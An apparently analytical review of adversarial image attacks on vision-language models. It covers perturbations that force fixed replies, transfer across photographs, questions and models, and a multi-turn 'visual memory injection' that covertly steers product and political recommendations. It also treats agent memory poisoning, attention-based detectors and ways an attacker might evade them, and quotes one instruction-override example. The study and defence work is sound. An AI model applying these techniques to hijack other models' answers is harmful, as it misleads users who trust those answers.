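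Small differences in this table mean little. Nearly all the GPT-4o and Gemini rates are multiples of a third of a point, which is consistent with 300 answers per rate rather than the 3,000 that 100 targets and 30 photographs would give. With 300 independent answers, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of between five and six points. Answers that share a target are not independent, so the real margin is probably wider.

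The full method's result with two random crops is hard to reconcile with the other results. Lu and colleagues report a success rate on GPT-4o of 42.0% with two crops, 61.7% with four, 64.7% with eight and 61.7% with 16. The two-crop version does worse than patch weighting alone (46.3%), even though it includes patch weighting as well as the attention-based crop and the learned starting point. The 20-point jump from two crops to four is also surprising, because doubling the number of crops only halves the variance.

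### How many photographs are enough?

The number of photographs used in the optimisation has a large effect.

| Photographs used | GPT-4o, seen | GPT-4o, unseen | Gemini, seen | Gemini, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% | 85.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% | 89.0% | 40.0% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 56.7% |

Training the perturbation on 20 photographs instead of two raises its success rate with GPT-4o from 9.0% to 61.7% on unseen photographs, but lowers it from 95.0% to 85.5% on seen ones. A perturbation trained on two photographs can still rely on their particular shadows and edges. Few such details are common to all 20, so the perturbation has to work without them, which makes it suit each photograph a little less well.

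The tradeoff strongly favours an attacker who doesn't know which photographs will come up, because the attack gains 53 points on unseen photographs and loses fewer than ten on seen ones. On Claude, the rate on unseen photographs rises from 2.3% to 15.0%.

Adding photographs still helps at 20, whereas adding questions stopped helping Multi-P after about ten. Going from ten to 20 photographs adds 19 points on GPT-4o, more than going from five to ten. Photographs probably vary more than the questions in Luo and colleagues' collection, many of which are about whether some object is visible.

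Lu and colleagues use 20 photographs or fewer because they assume that an attacker has only a small set for each target. But ordinary photographs are easy to find, and each extra one lengthens every round, so computation is the more likely limit. They did not test 50 or 100 photographs, so it is unclear whether using more would close the remaining 24-point gap between seen and unseen photographs, or whether the budget of 16/255 is too small for one perturbation to outweigh the content of every photograph.

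### New photographs and new questions together

The tests of TarVRoM-Attack vary the photograph but always ask for a description. Because the attack works on vision encoders, the perturbation should also affect answers to other questions, as encoder attacks on single photographs do. But a description that shares only a theme with the target gives little reason to expect correct answers about the target's details. If the model outputs "a child at a table" when the target is a child eating cake, it may not answer "cake" when asked what is on the plate.

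Transfer across both questions and images is much worse when the target is a fixed text. Luo and colleagues reported success rates near zero, though they optimised each perturbation on a single photograph. Liu and Lao optimised with many questions and tested on new images, and their target phrase appeared twice in 6,615 answers.

A test that separates the two kinds of transfer would use four conditions for each perturbation:

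| | Question used in optimisation | New question |
|---|---|---|
| **Photograph used in optimisation** | Does the attack work at all? | Cross-query transfer |
| **New photograph** | Cross-image transfer | Both together |

If the two changes reduced success independently, an attack that kept 80% of its success on new questions and 70% on new photographs would keep 56% when both changed. A lower figure would mean that each change reduces success more when combined with the other. For example, a perturbation might barely force the target output on a new photograph with the original question, and then fail when the question is harder. Mittal and colleagues' shared perturbation would be a good starting point for this test, provided that they counted how often the model produced the chosen text.

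### When the text carries the attack

The reverse case, optimising text to force the target across different images, looks far easier. Wang and colleagues changed the text's vectors directly, so the result need not correspond to real words. They appended these vectors to the original question and tested them with different VQAv2 images.

| Attack | Exact | Similar | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
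| PGD | 100% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| MIM | 98.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| VMA | 98.0% | 91.0% | 87.6% |
| Attention Hijacking | 100% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

PGD kept at most 25% of its success on irrelevant questions from the same dataset when the perturbation was in the image, compared with 91% here. VMA's image attacks scored at most 3.4% there, but VMA reaches 87.6% with text.

The most obvious difference is the size of the change. The text vectors have no imperceptibility limit, so they can move far from the vectors of ordinary words, into regions where they affect the answer much more strongly.

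The extra text vectors also stay separate from the image, so they enter the language model in the same form whatever the photograph shows. A pixel perturbation merges with the photograph before the encoder processes it, so its effect depends on the photograph. The text vectors also come after the image and the question, close to where the answer begins.

An ordinary written instruction can have a similar effect. Models learn to follow such instructions, so a user who types "Ignore the picture and reply only with 'None.'" will often get that reply whatever the photograph shows. An optimised text may work partly as a very forceful instruction. No ordinary picture has the same effect on every question, so an image attack has to produce an effect that the model did not learn in training.

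The result is more useful for understanding transfer than as a practical threat, because inserting arbitrary vectors requires access to the running model, and an attacker with that access could change the answer directly. A closer comparison with image attacks would keep each inserted vector near that of an ordinary word. If transfer then fell sharply, the high rates would be due mainly to the freedom to make large changes. If it stayed high, the separation between text and image would be the better explanation.

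The same reasoning suggests that a visible patch should transfer between photographs more easily than a faint perturbation, because a patch replaces the pixels it covers and so looks the same on every photograph. But the encoder still combines the patch with its surroundings, and the model still receives the rest of the picture, which can weaken the patch's effect.

### Several images in one conversation

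Many models accept several images at once, such as when a user asks for the differences between two photographs. An attacker may control only one of the images and may not know whether it will come first or last. The perturbation then has to work on an unknown photograph and alongside unknown clean images.

LAMP, the attack on multi-image models, has a loss term for each of these problems. One makes the tokens of perturbed images influence those of clean images, so the attacker need not alter every image. In the standard design, an image can only influence the tokens after it, so the order of the images matters. The other term makes the attack depend less on an image's position in the sequence.

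LAMP's losses push the model away from its normal behaviour instead of towards a chosen answer. A targeted version would face a further difficulty because the clean images give the model correct information to use in its reply. If a user uploads one perturbed and three clean photographs and asks what each one shows, the attack must suppress all four descriptions to force a single fixed sentence. Making the model misdescribe only the perturbed photograph would be a more modest goal, and the clean photographs would then matter less.

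## Perturbation size, target text and conversation

For a given model and attack method, the success rate depends on the allowed perturbation size, the optimisation settings, the target text and what comes before the user's question. The choice of target can matter more than the choice of method. On BLIP-2, an attack optimised with a single question succeeds 70% of the time when the target is "cat" and 10% when it is "sure".

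### Perturbation budget

The table compares four attacks with different perturbation budgets and also gives each budget as a share of the full pixel scale. The three figures for Attention Hijacking are for exact, similar and irrelevant questions.

| Budget | Share of scale | Attention Hijacking, InternVL-2.5 | Multi-P, OpenFlamingo | CroPA, OpenFlamingo | CIA, BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 92.0 / 84.8 / 73.6% | – | – | – |
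| 8/255 | 3.1% | 94.0 / 93.6 / 92.8% | 39% | 45% | 74.5% |
| 12/255 | 4.7% | 98.0 / 97.6 / 96.0% | – | – | – |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 100 / 99.6 / 99.6% | 62% | 74% | 83.5% |
| 32/255 | 12.5% | – | 64% | 75% | 94.6% |

When Wang and colleagues cut the perturbation limit for Attention Hijacking from 16/255 to 4/255, its success rate fell by 8 percentage points on the exact question and 26 on irrelevant ones. A small perturbation is usually enough to force the target after a known question but is less reliable after a new one. Even at 4/255, the attack succeeded 73.6% of the time on irrelevant questions, compared with 14.2% for the best standard attack with the same target at 16/255.

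A larger perturbation budget improves transfer to other questions much less for an ordinary attack such as PGD than for Attention Hijacking. In Wang and colleagues' test with the target "No, there is nothing in the image", PGD already succeeded on 98% of the original questions with a smaller budget. Raising the budget to 16/255 increased its success on other questions only from 33.6% to 39.6%, while Attention Hijacking's success rose from 82.0% to 95.6%. Once PGD's loss on its one question is close to zero, minimizing that loss does not push the attack to use the larger budget to make the image work with other questions.

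Luo and colleagues found that CroPA's average success rate rose by 29 points when the perturbation limit increased from 8/255 to 16/255, but by only one more point at 32/255. Between 16/255 and 32/255, success rose from 92% to 98% on general questions and from 34% to 42% on captioning, but fell from 70% to 59% on classification. They give no reason for the fall. At 8/255, CroPA did worse than Multi-P on classification (48% against 56%) and captioning (3% against 6%). Optimising against harder questions may help only when the perturbation can be large enough to overcome them.

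CIA still gained 11 points between 16/255 and 32/255, so the usual budget is not a general ceiling.

None of these three papers measures how visible the perturbations are. Wang and colleagues say that larger budgets make perturbations more perceptible, and Yang and colleagues warn that users may notice them more easily. One test would be to show people a clean and a perturbed copy of a photograph and ask which is which. If they were right about half the time, the perturbation would be invisible in practice. Without such a test, nobody can say how much easier a perturbation is to notice at 16/255 than at 4/255.

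### Step size and number of steps

PGD's steps have a fixed size, so they can overshoot. If the best value for one pixel is 120.5 and the step is 1, the value will jump back and forth between 120 and 121. One such pixel hardly matters, but PGD changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image at once.

Wang and colleagues plotted the loss for five images. With PGD and the momentum attack, it fell steadily at first, then oscillated strongly after 100 to 200 steps. The step size in their attack shrinks, starting at 1/255 for most models and ending at about a hundredth of that, so the last 100 steps together change a pixel value by no more than 1/255. The shrinking steps stabilize the attack, but without the attention term they do not help with irrelevant questions.

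The number of steps matters more when the attack optimises against several questions. Between 300 and 1,900 steps, Luo and colleagues' curve for Single-P, which uses one question, stayed almost flat, while their curves for Multi-P and CroPA kept rising until after 1,000 steps and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues stopped their standard attacks at 300 steps, but these also used one question, so a longer run would probably not have improved their transfer much.

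Too many optimisation steps can reduce transfer. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) compared runs of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 steps for an attack that has to keep working through a long conversation. Going from 500 to 2,000 steps improved the attack at almost every conversation length. Using 8,000 steps brought no consistent further gain and did worse in a conversation about holidays that the optimisation had not used, which they interpret as overfitting.

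### Does the meaning of the target matter?

Luo and colleagues tried six target texts on OpenFlamingo and concluded that an attack's success on new questions was unlikely to depend on the target's meaning or length. They also saw no link between success and how common the target's words are. The table compares their overall success rates with those from the reproduction by Mittal and colleagues.

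| Target | Single-P | Multi-P | CroPA | CroPA, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metaphor | 37% | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| I am sorry | 36% | 69% | 83% | 80% |
| unknown | 22% | 62% | 74% | 77% |
| very good | 27% | 59% | 71% | 70% |
| too late | 21% | 60% | 70% | 69% |
| not sure | 17% | 31% | 55% | 50% |

The six targets rank in the same order in both CroPA columns, so the differences between them are probably not just noise, although the two studies shared code and settings. Luo and colleagues point out that "not sure" is a natural answer for a model, yet it does much worse than "metaphor", an odd reply to almost any question.

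Mittal and colleagues suggest that targets such as "not sure" and "too late" do badly on classification and captioning because they are abstract and have no clear visual content. "Metaphor" has no clear visual content either, but it has the highest success rate in both studies.

#### Concrete nouns on BLIP-2

Yang and colleagues' results on BLIP-2 seem to show that the target's meaning has a clear effect. Their 21 one-word targets fall into three groups of seven. The single-question attack averaged 60% on common objects, 34% on harmful objects and 17% on what they call emotional words, a group that also includes "yes", "no" and "unknown". On LLaVA and InstructBLIP, common objects again scored highest with every method.

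They suggest that emotional words lack a visual counterpart, that common words benefit from appearing most often in the training data, and that safety training may block harmful words. But "yes" and "no" are also very common, and they reached only 17% and 18%. Safety training cannot explain the results on BLIP-2 either, because the version they attacked uses OPT, a language model that had no safety training. Being concrete is also not enough by itself, since "drug" (25%) did slightly worse than "good" (29%).

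Splitting the results by type of request suggests another explanation. These are the rates for the single-question attack:

| Target | Classification | Captioning | Questions about the image | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 87.1% | 86.4% | 43.0% | 72.2% |
| cat | 88.4% | 80.7% | 41.9% | 70.3% |
| gun | 57.9% | 61.5% | 23.8% | 47.7% |
| good | 52.4% | 25.9% | 8.2% | 28.8% |
| no | 13.1% | 7.1% | 32.2% | 17.5% |
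| yes | 8.6% | 3.6% | 39.0% | 17.1% |
| sure | 18.7% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 9.7% |

"Yes" is almost as easy to force as "cat" when the user asks a question about the image, but it nearly always fails when the user wants a caption. Success seems to depend on whether the target would be a plausible reply to the request. A noun can label or describe a picture, and "yes" can answer "Can you see the sky in the image?" This would also explain why the noun "metaphor" succeeded on 92% of classification prompts in Luo and colleagues' test, while "not sure" succeeded on 30%.

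Some of these successes may not be caused by the attack. A model shown a clean photograph of a beach will say "yes" when asked whether the sky is visible. If the scoring accepts any answer that contains the target, nouns have a further advantage because "cat" fits into a normal caption more easily than "sure" does.

Concrete nouns are therefore easier targets in this experiment, but the results do not show that concreteness is the reason. A fair test would compare concrete and abstract nouns, such as "accordion" and "metaphor", that have the same number of tokens and are about equally likely before the attack. The starting probability matters a great deal because it sets the initial loss, which is 4.6 for a target with a probability of one in 100 and 13.8 for one with a probability of one in a million. The test would also need the same photographs and questions for every target, exact matching,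 success rates on clean images and far more than seven words per group.

The target may matter less when the attack is stronger. On BLIP-2, the gap between common-object and emotional-word targets was 43 points for the single-question attack but 19 for CIA.

### Length of the target

Luo and colleagues also tested longer phrases. CroPA succeeded in 79% of cases with "I need a new phone" but 45% with "I cannot answer" and 49% with "I do not know", so a longer phrase is not always a harder target.

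Their results do suggest that targets of more than one word succeed less often. Besides "unknown" and "metaphor", they tested three violent words, such as "bomb", which had success rates of 84% to 90%. The five one-word targets average 84%, and the seven phrases average 65%. This comparison covers only 12 targets and assumes that all the tests used OpenFlamingo.

The three lowest rates belong to "I cannot answer", "I do not know" and "not sure", which all express doubt or refusal. One possible reason is that a model can easily continue these phrases, as in "I do not know what this is", and an output with any extra word is not an exact match. The results table also spells one target "I do not knnow". If the experiment used that spelling, the attack also had to make the model reproduce the typo.

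#### Random lists of words

Wang and colleagues tested length more directly by making InternVL-2.5 output random lists of 20 to 100 words, starting with "apple chair river happy walk". In an ordinary sentence, the first few words make the rest more likely. After "Sorry, I cannot", for example, the language model is likely to continue with "assist" with little influence from the image. In a random list, the earlier words do almost nothing to make the next one more likely, so the perturbed image has to determine nearly every word.

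With lists of up to 60 words, Attention Hijacking still produced the exact list for more than 90% of exact questions and remained effective on rewordings. Longer lists succeeded less often, particularly after irrelevant questions, although some attacks worked even with 100-word lists.

If errors are independent, each word in a 60-word list must be correct about 99.8% of the time for the whole list to succeed 90% of the time. At the same reliability, a 100-word list would succeed 84% of the time. Longer lists therefore succeed less often even if no single word becomes harder to force. The result also shows that a faint perturbation can force much more text than the short targets used in most tests, at least when the attacker has full access to the model.

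### Example images before the question

Some models accept worked examples, each with an image and a suitable answer, before the image the user asks about. Luo and colleagues optimised images without examples, then added two examples when testing OpenFlamingo. CroPA's success rate fell from 74% to 70%, and Multi-P's fell from 62% to 54%. Luo and colleagues attribute the losses to the difference between optimisation and test conditions.

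In the reproduction by Mittal and colleagues, CroPA fell further, from 77% to 66%, and almost all of the loss came from captioning:

| Request | CroPA, no examples | CroPA, two examples | Multi-P, no examples | Multi-P, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 96.8% | 94.4% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Specific questions | 98.8% | 99.4% | 87.4% | 94.2% |
| Classification | 70.7% | 68.6% | 55.5% | 56.3% |
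| Captioning | 42.0% | 3.0% | 28.5% | 0.1% |

Multi-P improved on every other kind of request. If a longer context were enough to weaken the attack, the rates for those requests should have fallen too. The examples may instead affect the form of the model's answers. Two examples of full captions make a one-word answer such as "unknown" less likely, while examples of questions with short answers could make it more likely.

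The original study does not show the same pattern. With two examples, CroPA's captioning rate fell only from 34% to 26%, while its classification rate rose from 70% to 76%. The effect may therefore depend on which examples the model sees.

### Several turns of conversation

Users often ask more than one question about a photograph they upload, which is a particular problem for someone who protects a private photograph with the target "unknown". If each question has a 74% chance of producing that answer and the outcomes are independent, the chance that five questions all produce it is only 22%.

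An attacker may not want the target to appear every time, because a model that answers every question by recommending the same phone will soon arouse suspicion. Schlarmann and Hein therefore designed Visual Memory Injection (VMI) to leave the model's behaviour normal until the user raises a chosen topic. For example, the model should recommend GameStop when the user asks which stock to buy. The adversarial image has to work even when the earlier conversation and the wording of the final question change.

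#### How the attack works

VMI adds two losses:

L = L(normal answer, first question) + L(target, earlier conversation and final question)

The first term preserves a useful answer to the opening question, such as the correct name of a landmark. The second makes the target likely when the chosen topic comes up. At first, the earlier conversation contains only the opening question and answer. Every five steps, the attack adds another exchange until the conversation reaches eight turns, then returns to the opening exchange alone. This prevents the perturbation from fitting only one length of conversation.

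Schlarmann and Hein limited the perturbation to 8/255, half the usual size, and attacked Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. They tested four targets, including a non-existent Apple car and a party called the National Freedom Party, with 20 photographs for each. The longest test conversations had 27 turns, with an opening question, 25 unrelated questions and then the question on the chosen topic. They fixed the earlier answers during optimisation but let the model write its own in the test.

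A conversation counted as a success only if the final answer contained the target's keywords and named no rival product or party, and no earlier answer showed any trace of the target. Four people checked 56 answers from successful conversations and agreed with every verdict. They did not review failures, so they could not have found successes that the keyword rule missed.

#### What survived

Every combination of model and target produced some successful images, and some still worked after more than 10,000 tokens of conversation. Schlarmann and Hein plot the success rates as curves instead of listing them. With 20 photographs per target, each accounts for five percentage points, so small differences between curves mean little.

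On Qwen3-VL with the stock target, an ordinary attack with one question and one answer failed almost completely after the first turn. Adding the normal first answer helped in very short conversations, and including eight turns of context helped at all lengths. Varying the number of turns worked best, especially in long conversations. As with questions and photographs, the attack works better under the kinds of variation included in its optimisation.

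VMI also worked in conversations that included none of the questions used in the optimisation, including a connected discussion of holiday plans. Rewording both the opening and final questions reduced success only slightly. When the target text appeared in unrelated answers, it was usually early in the conversation.

The published conversations also show less obvious side effects. Qwen2.5-VL suggested Seville as a holiday destination to one user after seeing a photograph of a landmark there. It told another user that the picture could not help to organise an email inbox. In one failure, Qwen3-VL recommended an Apple iMac to someone who wanted a car, then explained that the iMac was a desktop computer.

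#### Why an image keeps its effect

The simplest explanation is that the image tokens stay in the model's input, so the model can use them for every new answer. But their share of the input shrinks as the conversation grows. In the earlier example with 256 image tokens, Attention Hijacking's threshold gave the image 95% of the attention when the question had 20 tokens. With 10,000 tokens of text, the same ratio would give the image less than 4%. Wang and colleagues tested only single questions, so it is unclear whether their attack would still work in a long conversation.

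The effect can also persist after the model loses access to the image. A model keeps the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In an example from *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026), Qwen3-VL could attend to the perturbed image only during the first turn. After six unrelated questions with the image masked, it still gave the attacker's answer about which stock to buy. The image could influence that answer only through the cached vectors of the first question and answer, which contained information from the image.

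This agrees with Kaduri and colleagues' finding that question tokens hold a compressed version of the image. It also suggests that hiding an image after its first use is not a reliable defence. Recomputing the text without the image should remove the stored information, although any false statement already in the conversation would remain. One example does not show how often the effect persists.

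Some AI agents also save images and notes in a long-term memory and retrieve them in later conversations. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), perturbed images caused agents to retrieve memories planted by the attacker in 90% to 94% of cases across five models. Answers to ordinary questions were almost as accurate as before, so answer quality would not reveal the attack. The effect depends on the memory system finding the planted entry, so the perturbed image does not have to stay in the same conversation.

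## Processed images, detectors and other models

Websites compress uploaded images, users crop them, and an attacker often doesn't know which model will process them. Ordinary processing lowers Attention Hijacking's success on irrelevant questions by about 30 percentage points, and the attack's images transfer poorly to other models. Attacks on the vision encoder transfer between models much better, but they change what a model perceives without forcing it to output a fixed sentence.

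### Noise, compression, rotation and cropping

Wang and colleagues processed finished attack images in four ways before giving them to InternVL-2.5 as input. The target response was "Sorry, I cannot assist with it". The table lists success rates for exact, similar and irrelevant questions.

| Processing | Attention Hijacking | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 99.6 / 99.6% | 80.0 / 22.8 / 1.2% |
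| Added noise | 89.4 / 85.8 / 70.0% | 71.8 / 20.4 / 1.0% |
| JPEG compression | 75.8 / 76.2 / 62.0% | 71.8 / 19.7 / 1.0% |
| Rotation | 81.0 / 76.0 / 70.4% | 70.0 / 18.6 / 0.9% |
| Cropping to the centre | 80.0 / 78.2 / 74.0% | 68.0 / 20.0 / 0.7% |

Attention Hijacking averages 69.1% on irrelevant questions across the four kinds of processing. Wang and colleagues report 75.2%, but their average also includes the unprocessed images.

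After JPEG compression, PGD keeps 88% of its success on the question it was optimised for, compared with 82% for Attention Hijacking, and the two attacks' success rates differ by only four percentage points. Attention Hijacking keeps its large advantage on new questions, where PGD rarely succeeded even before compression.

Processing the image also makes the attack's success depend more on the question. Without processing, Attention Hijacking does almost equally well on exact and irrelevant questions, but added noise opens a gap of 19 points and JPEG compression a gap of 14. This may be because the target token wins by a smaller margin on irrelevant questions. For example, if the token's score leads by 3 on the exact question and by 2 on an irrelevant one, and compression reduces both leads by 2.5, the attack still succeeds on the exact question but fails on the irrelevant one.

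Wang and colleagues describe an optimisation with no image processing, so the attack was not tuned to survive it. Optimising on compressed and cropped copies would probably make the attack more robust to processing, just as optimising on varied questions and photographs helps it work on new ones. However, Wang and colleagues do not give the JPEG quality, rotation angle or amount of noise, and a service that compresses images heavily might stop many more attacks than this test suggests.

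JPEG compression also makes these attacks less reliable for protecting private photographs. About a quarter of them failed after compression even on the original question, and a photograph's owner cannot control how a website compresses it.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested four image-processing defences against its own untargeted attack on the vision encoder. Eight models each produced a one-sentence description, and the attack counted as successful when a judge model classified the description as not fitting the original image.

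| Defence | Average success of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Fewer colour levels | 40.3% |
| A network trained to remove perturbations | 30.8% |
| JPEG compression | 28.9% |
| A diffusion model that adds noise and reconstructs the picture | 25.8% |

These averages are calculated from the individual models' rates because three of the published averages do not match those rates. JPEG compression did nearly as well as the diffusion model and needs far less computation. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes, which cannot be ruled out because the test gives no rate for clean pictures.

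### Detecting an attack with an irrelevant question

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, look for signs of an attack in the model's attention. Their detector asks a question unrelated to the user's, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignores the reply. The defender prepares it as follows:

1. Take 5,000 clean photographs and make a perturbed copy of each with PGD.
2. Show all 10,000 pictures to the model with the probe question, and record how strongly the first word of the answer attends to each image token. InstructBLIP with the Vicuna-7B language model has 32 layers and 32 image tokens. Keeping only the highest weight among the heads in each layer gives 1,024 numbers per picture.
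3. Train a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to separate clean from perturbed pictures using these numbers.

Checking a new picture then takes one extra run of the model. Zhang, Xie and colleagues chose a yes-or-no question because such questions produce more regular attention patterns than questions about numbers or other details. Clean and perturbed pictures differed enough that a small decision tree using only two of the 1,024 numbers classified 88% of them correctly.

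The table gives results for InstructBLIP. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and detection rates.

| Test pictures and attack | Attacks detected | False alarms on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, PGD | 96.5% | 1% |
| COCO, another white-box attack | 97.8% | 1% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 93.8% | 10% |
| ImageNet, another white-box attack | 95.8% | 10% |
| NIPS 2017, black-box attack (four versions of the model) | 98–100% | 4–11% |

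The classifier was trained on COCO photographs, so the other two collections are a better guide to practical use. The table suggests that unfamiliar photographs cause the false alarms. Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute some of them to attacks that differ from those used in training, but a false alarm occurs on a picture that hasn't been attacked. One COCO result, for an attack on the vision encoder, does show 10% false alarms, but all its figures are identical to those for ImageNet, so it may be a copying error.

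Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high when attacks are rare. If one upload in 1,000 carries a perturbation, then in a million uploads the detector would catch about 965 of the 1,000 attacks and flag nearly 10,000 clean pictures. Requiring an alarm from three different probe questions reduced false alarms on ImageNet from 10% to 5.7%, but it also lowered detection of PGD from 93.8% to 90.3%.

Smaller perturbations are harder to detect. The detection rate fell from 98.5% with a budget of 16/255 to 82.8% with 4/255 and 38.2% with 2/255. At 4/255, Attention Hijacking still forced its target on 73.6% of irrelevant questions, although this was on a different model from the one used in the detection test.

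All the models tested were versions of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and each needed its own classifier. The classifiers' accuracy may differ for models that pass on hundreds of image tokens instead of 32.

The white-box attacks in these tests were untargeted, and no attacker knew about the detector. Attention Hijacking shows that a perturbation can steer attention weights, so an attacker who knew the probe question could try to keep the attention pattern normal for it. A secret or randomly chosen probe would make this harder, because the normal pattern would have to transfer to a question the attacker had not used.

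### The better a sentence transfers, the easier it is to expose

A defender can also test an image by asking the model an unrelated question. If the model replies "Sorry, I cannot assist with it" when asked how many sides a triangle has, the image is suspect. Attention Hijacking forced its target on 95.7% of irrelevant questions for InternVL-2.5, so a single question should expose nearly every image. The rate for LLaVA-1.5 was 67.4%, so two questions would expose about 89% of those images if the outcomes were independent. PGD's images would usually pass this test because they rarely force the target on unrelated questions, but they also fail on most questions that users might ask.

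The check depends on choosing a question to which the target output is not a sensible answer. For example, "Is there a clock?" would not expose an image that always forces "No". A forced refusal might also look like ordinary caution, though this is less likely if the question is about triangles.

An image that changes only the perceived content gives no such clue. A model that misidentifies a dog as a cat still answers correctly when asked how many sides a triangle has or whether the photograph contains a clock. To find the error, a defender would have to check the answer against, for example, the model's answer for a compressed copy of the image or another model's description. An attack that survives compression or fools both models would pass this check. Schlarmann and Hein's attack, which leaves answers normal until the user raises a chosen topic, would also pass.

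Attention patterns might reveal some adversarial images. PIP's classifier was trained on attacks on the model's answer, but it also detected every adversarial image in tests of an untargeted attack on the vision encoder. A targeted attack that gives the image coherent new content could be harder to detect this way.

### Training the vision encoder to resist

A developer can also defend against perturbed images by training the vision encoder on them, so that it produces nearly the same vectors with and without the perturbation. In the standard design, this should help with every question because the encoder never receives the question. However, a small remaining difference in the vectors could still strongly affect the language model's output.

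Zhang, Bai and colleagues say that such training requires large amounts of data and computation, and that the gains often do not fully carry over to the complete VLM. They did not test a hardened encoder. A good test would let the attacker optimise against the whole hardened model and then ask exact, similar and irrelevant questions. If the attack's success rate dropped equally for all three, the encoder would be blocking the perturbation in general. If it dropped mainly for irrelevant questions, the attacker could still force the target output but would need to guess the question.

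### Why a forced sentence rarely reaches another model

Wang and colleagues made adversarial images using InternVL-2.5 and tested them on Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL. They describe transfer as weak for Attention Hijacking and for all three standard attacks. They give no figures, so their result does not show whether the attention term improves or worsens transfer between models.

CroPA also transfers poorly between models. Its success rate between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP was at most 8%, which Luo and colleagues describe as around 10%. Both models use a Q-Former, but the tested versions have different language models, OPT-2.7b in BLIP-2 and Vicuna-7b in InstructBLIP.

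The likely reason is that a forced sentence exploits an accident of one model's training. Two models both output "dog" for a picture of a dog because their training rewarded that answer. Neither was trained to output "unknown" in response to a certain faint pattern, so there is no particular reason to expect a pattern that has this effect on one model to have it on the other. An attack optimised against the whole model can use any such accident, including how a few attention heads react to unusual image tokens.

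Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect could break when models differ in their vision encoder, connecting module, language model or attention patterns. They also mention tokenisation. Two models may split the same target into different tokens, so the attack may have been optimised for a sequence that the second model would not normally produce.

Exact targets make matters worse, because every token has to survive the change of model.

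### What carries over between vision encoders

Attacks on the vision encoder avoid part of this problem because they are not meant to control particular words. Zhang, Bai and colleagues divide the transfer of these attacks into two steps. The perturbation must first disturb the other model's encoder, and the disturbed image vectors must then change the language model's answer.

The choice of surrogate strongly affects the first step. The table gives success rates on LLaVA for two untargeted attacks, one by Zhang, Bai and colleagues and an earlier one called VT-Attack.

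| Surrogate encoder | Grounding-Driven Attack | VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, which LLaVA also uses | 55.4% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | 28.4% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | 28.4% |
| DINOv2 | 19.6% | 19.2% |

CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text, whereas DINOv2 learned from images alone. Similar training therefore seems to help attacks transfer, although the encoders also differ in other ways.

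The type of encoder alone does not predict how often the attack succeeds. OpenFlamingo uses the same type of CLIP encoder as LLaVA, but the attack succeeded on it 99.8% of the time. OpenFlamingo also makes many more mistakes on clean images in the other tests, which may explain part of the difference.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also compared which parts of a picture are most important to different models. They took the most important fifth of the patches for each of two models and divided the number of shared patches by the number in at least one of the two sets. LLaVA and the type of encoder it uses scored 0.112, about the same as two random fifths would (0.11), so the regions most important to an encoder are not necessarily those that the language model uses. A map of the regions that best match a written description of the picture overlapped more with LLaVA's regions, scoring 0.223.

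Their attack therefore concentrates the perturbation on the regions that match a description. This accounts for much of its advantage, but it also loosens the usual limit on each pixel, because the budget of 8/255 is only an average over the pixels. With the default settings, every pixel may change by 1.6/255, and the rest of the budget goes to the described regions. If these regions cover a fifth of the picture and the rest of the budget is spread evenly over them, their pixels may change by up to 33.6/255. With the same limit for every pixel, the attack succeeded on LLaVA 48.8% of the time, less than three percentage points above VT-Attack.

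#### Other tasks

Besides describing images, Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested choosing among ten object categories and answering questions from TextVQA, which often require reading text in a picture. The attack raised the share of wrong answers, averaged over eight models, from 17.5% to 60.7% for categories and from 42.0% to 64.0% for TextVQA. The attack did not use the questions, so it works for more than one kind of request. But each task had its own pictures, so the results do not show how often one image misleads a model on all three tasks.

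### Closed models

Zhang, Bai and colleagues' attack succeeded on only 16.6% of images for GPT-4o and 12.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash when it used a single surrogate. With three CLIP surrogates and random changes to the image during optimisation, the rates rose to 80.0% and 66.8%, and the attack reached 81.7% on GPT-5.4. VT-Attack reached 64.3% on GPT-4o with the same additions, so most of the improvement does not depend on the new method. The prompt was always "Describe the image in one sentence", and any description that no longer fitted the original image counted as a success.

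*One Attack to Fool Them All*, published in September 2026, studies the harder goal of making a model describe a chosen target picture. Its method, O-Attack, matches the target in several late layers of three CLIP surrogates, while most earlier attacks use only the last. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates at each step, so the perturbation cannot rely on any one of them. In simplified form, the loss is

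loss = −(average similarity to the target) + λ × (variance of the similarity)

where the average and variance cover all surrogates and random crops. Suppose one perturbation has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 with three surrogates, and another has 0.7 with each. Both average 0.7, but the first has a variance of 0.08 and the second has none. The attack prefers the second, because an unknown model may resemble the surrogate on which the first does badly. A similar pair of terms compares the image with written captions.

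O-Attack succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average across ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack using the same surrogates. The models were again asked for a description, and success required a judge's score above 0.5. Removing the random switching lowered the average on six of the models from 81.4% to 71.2%.

More reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5 from O-Attack. The attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, though the six-point difference may be due to chance. Newer models have since become the strongest, and some may resist attacks better. The improved M-Attack, for example, did much worse on GPT-6 Astra than on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

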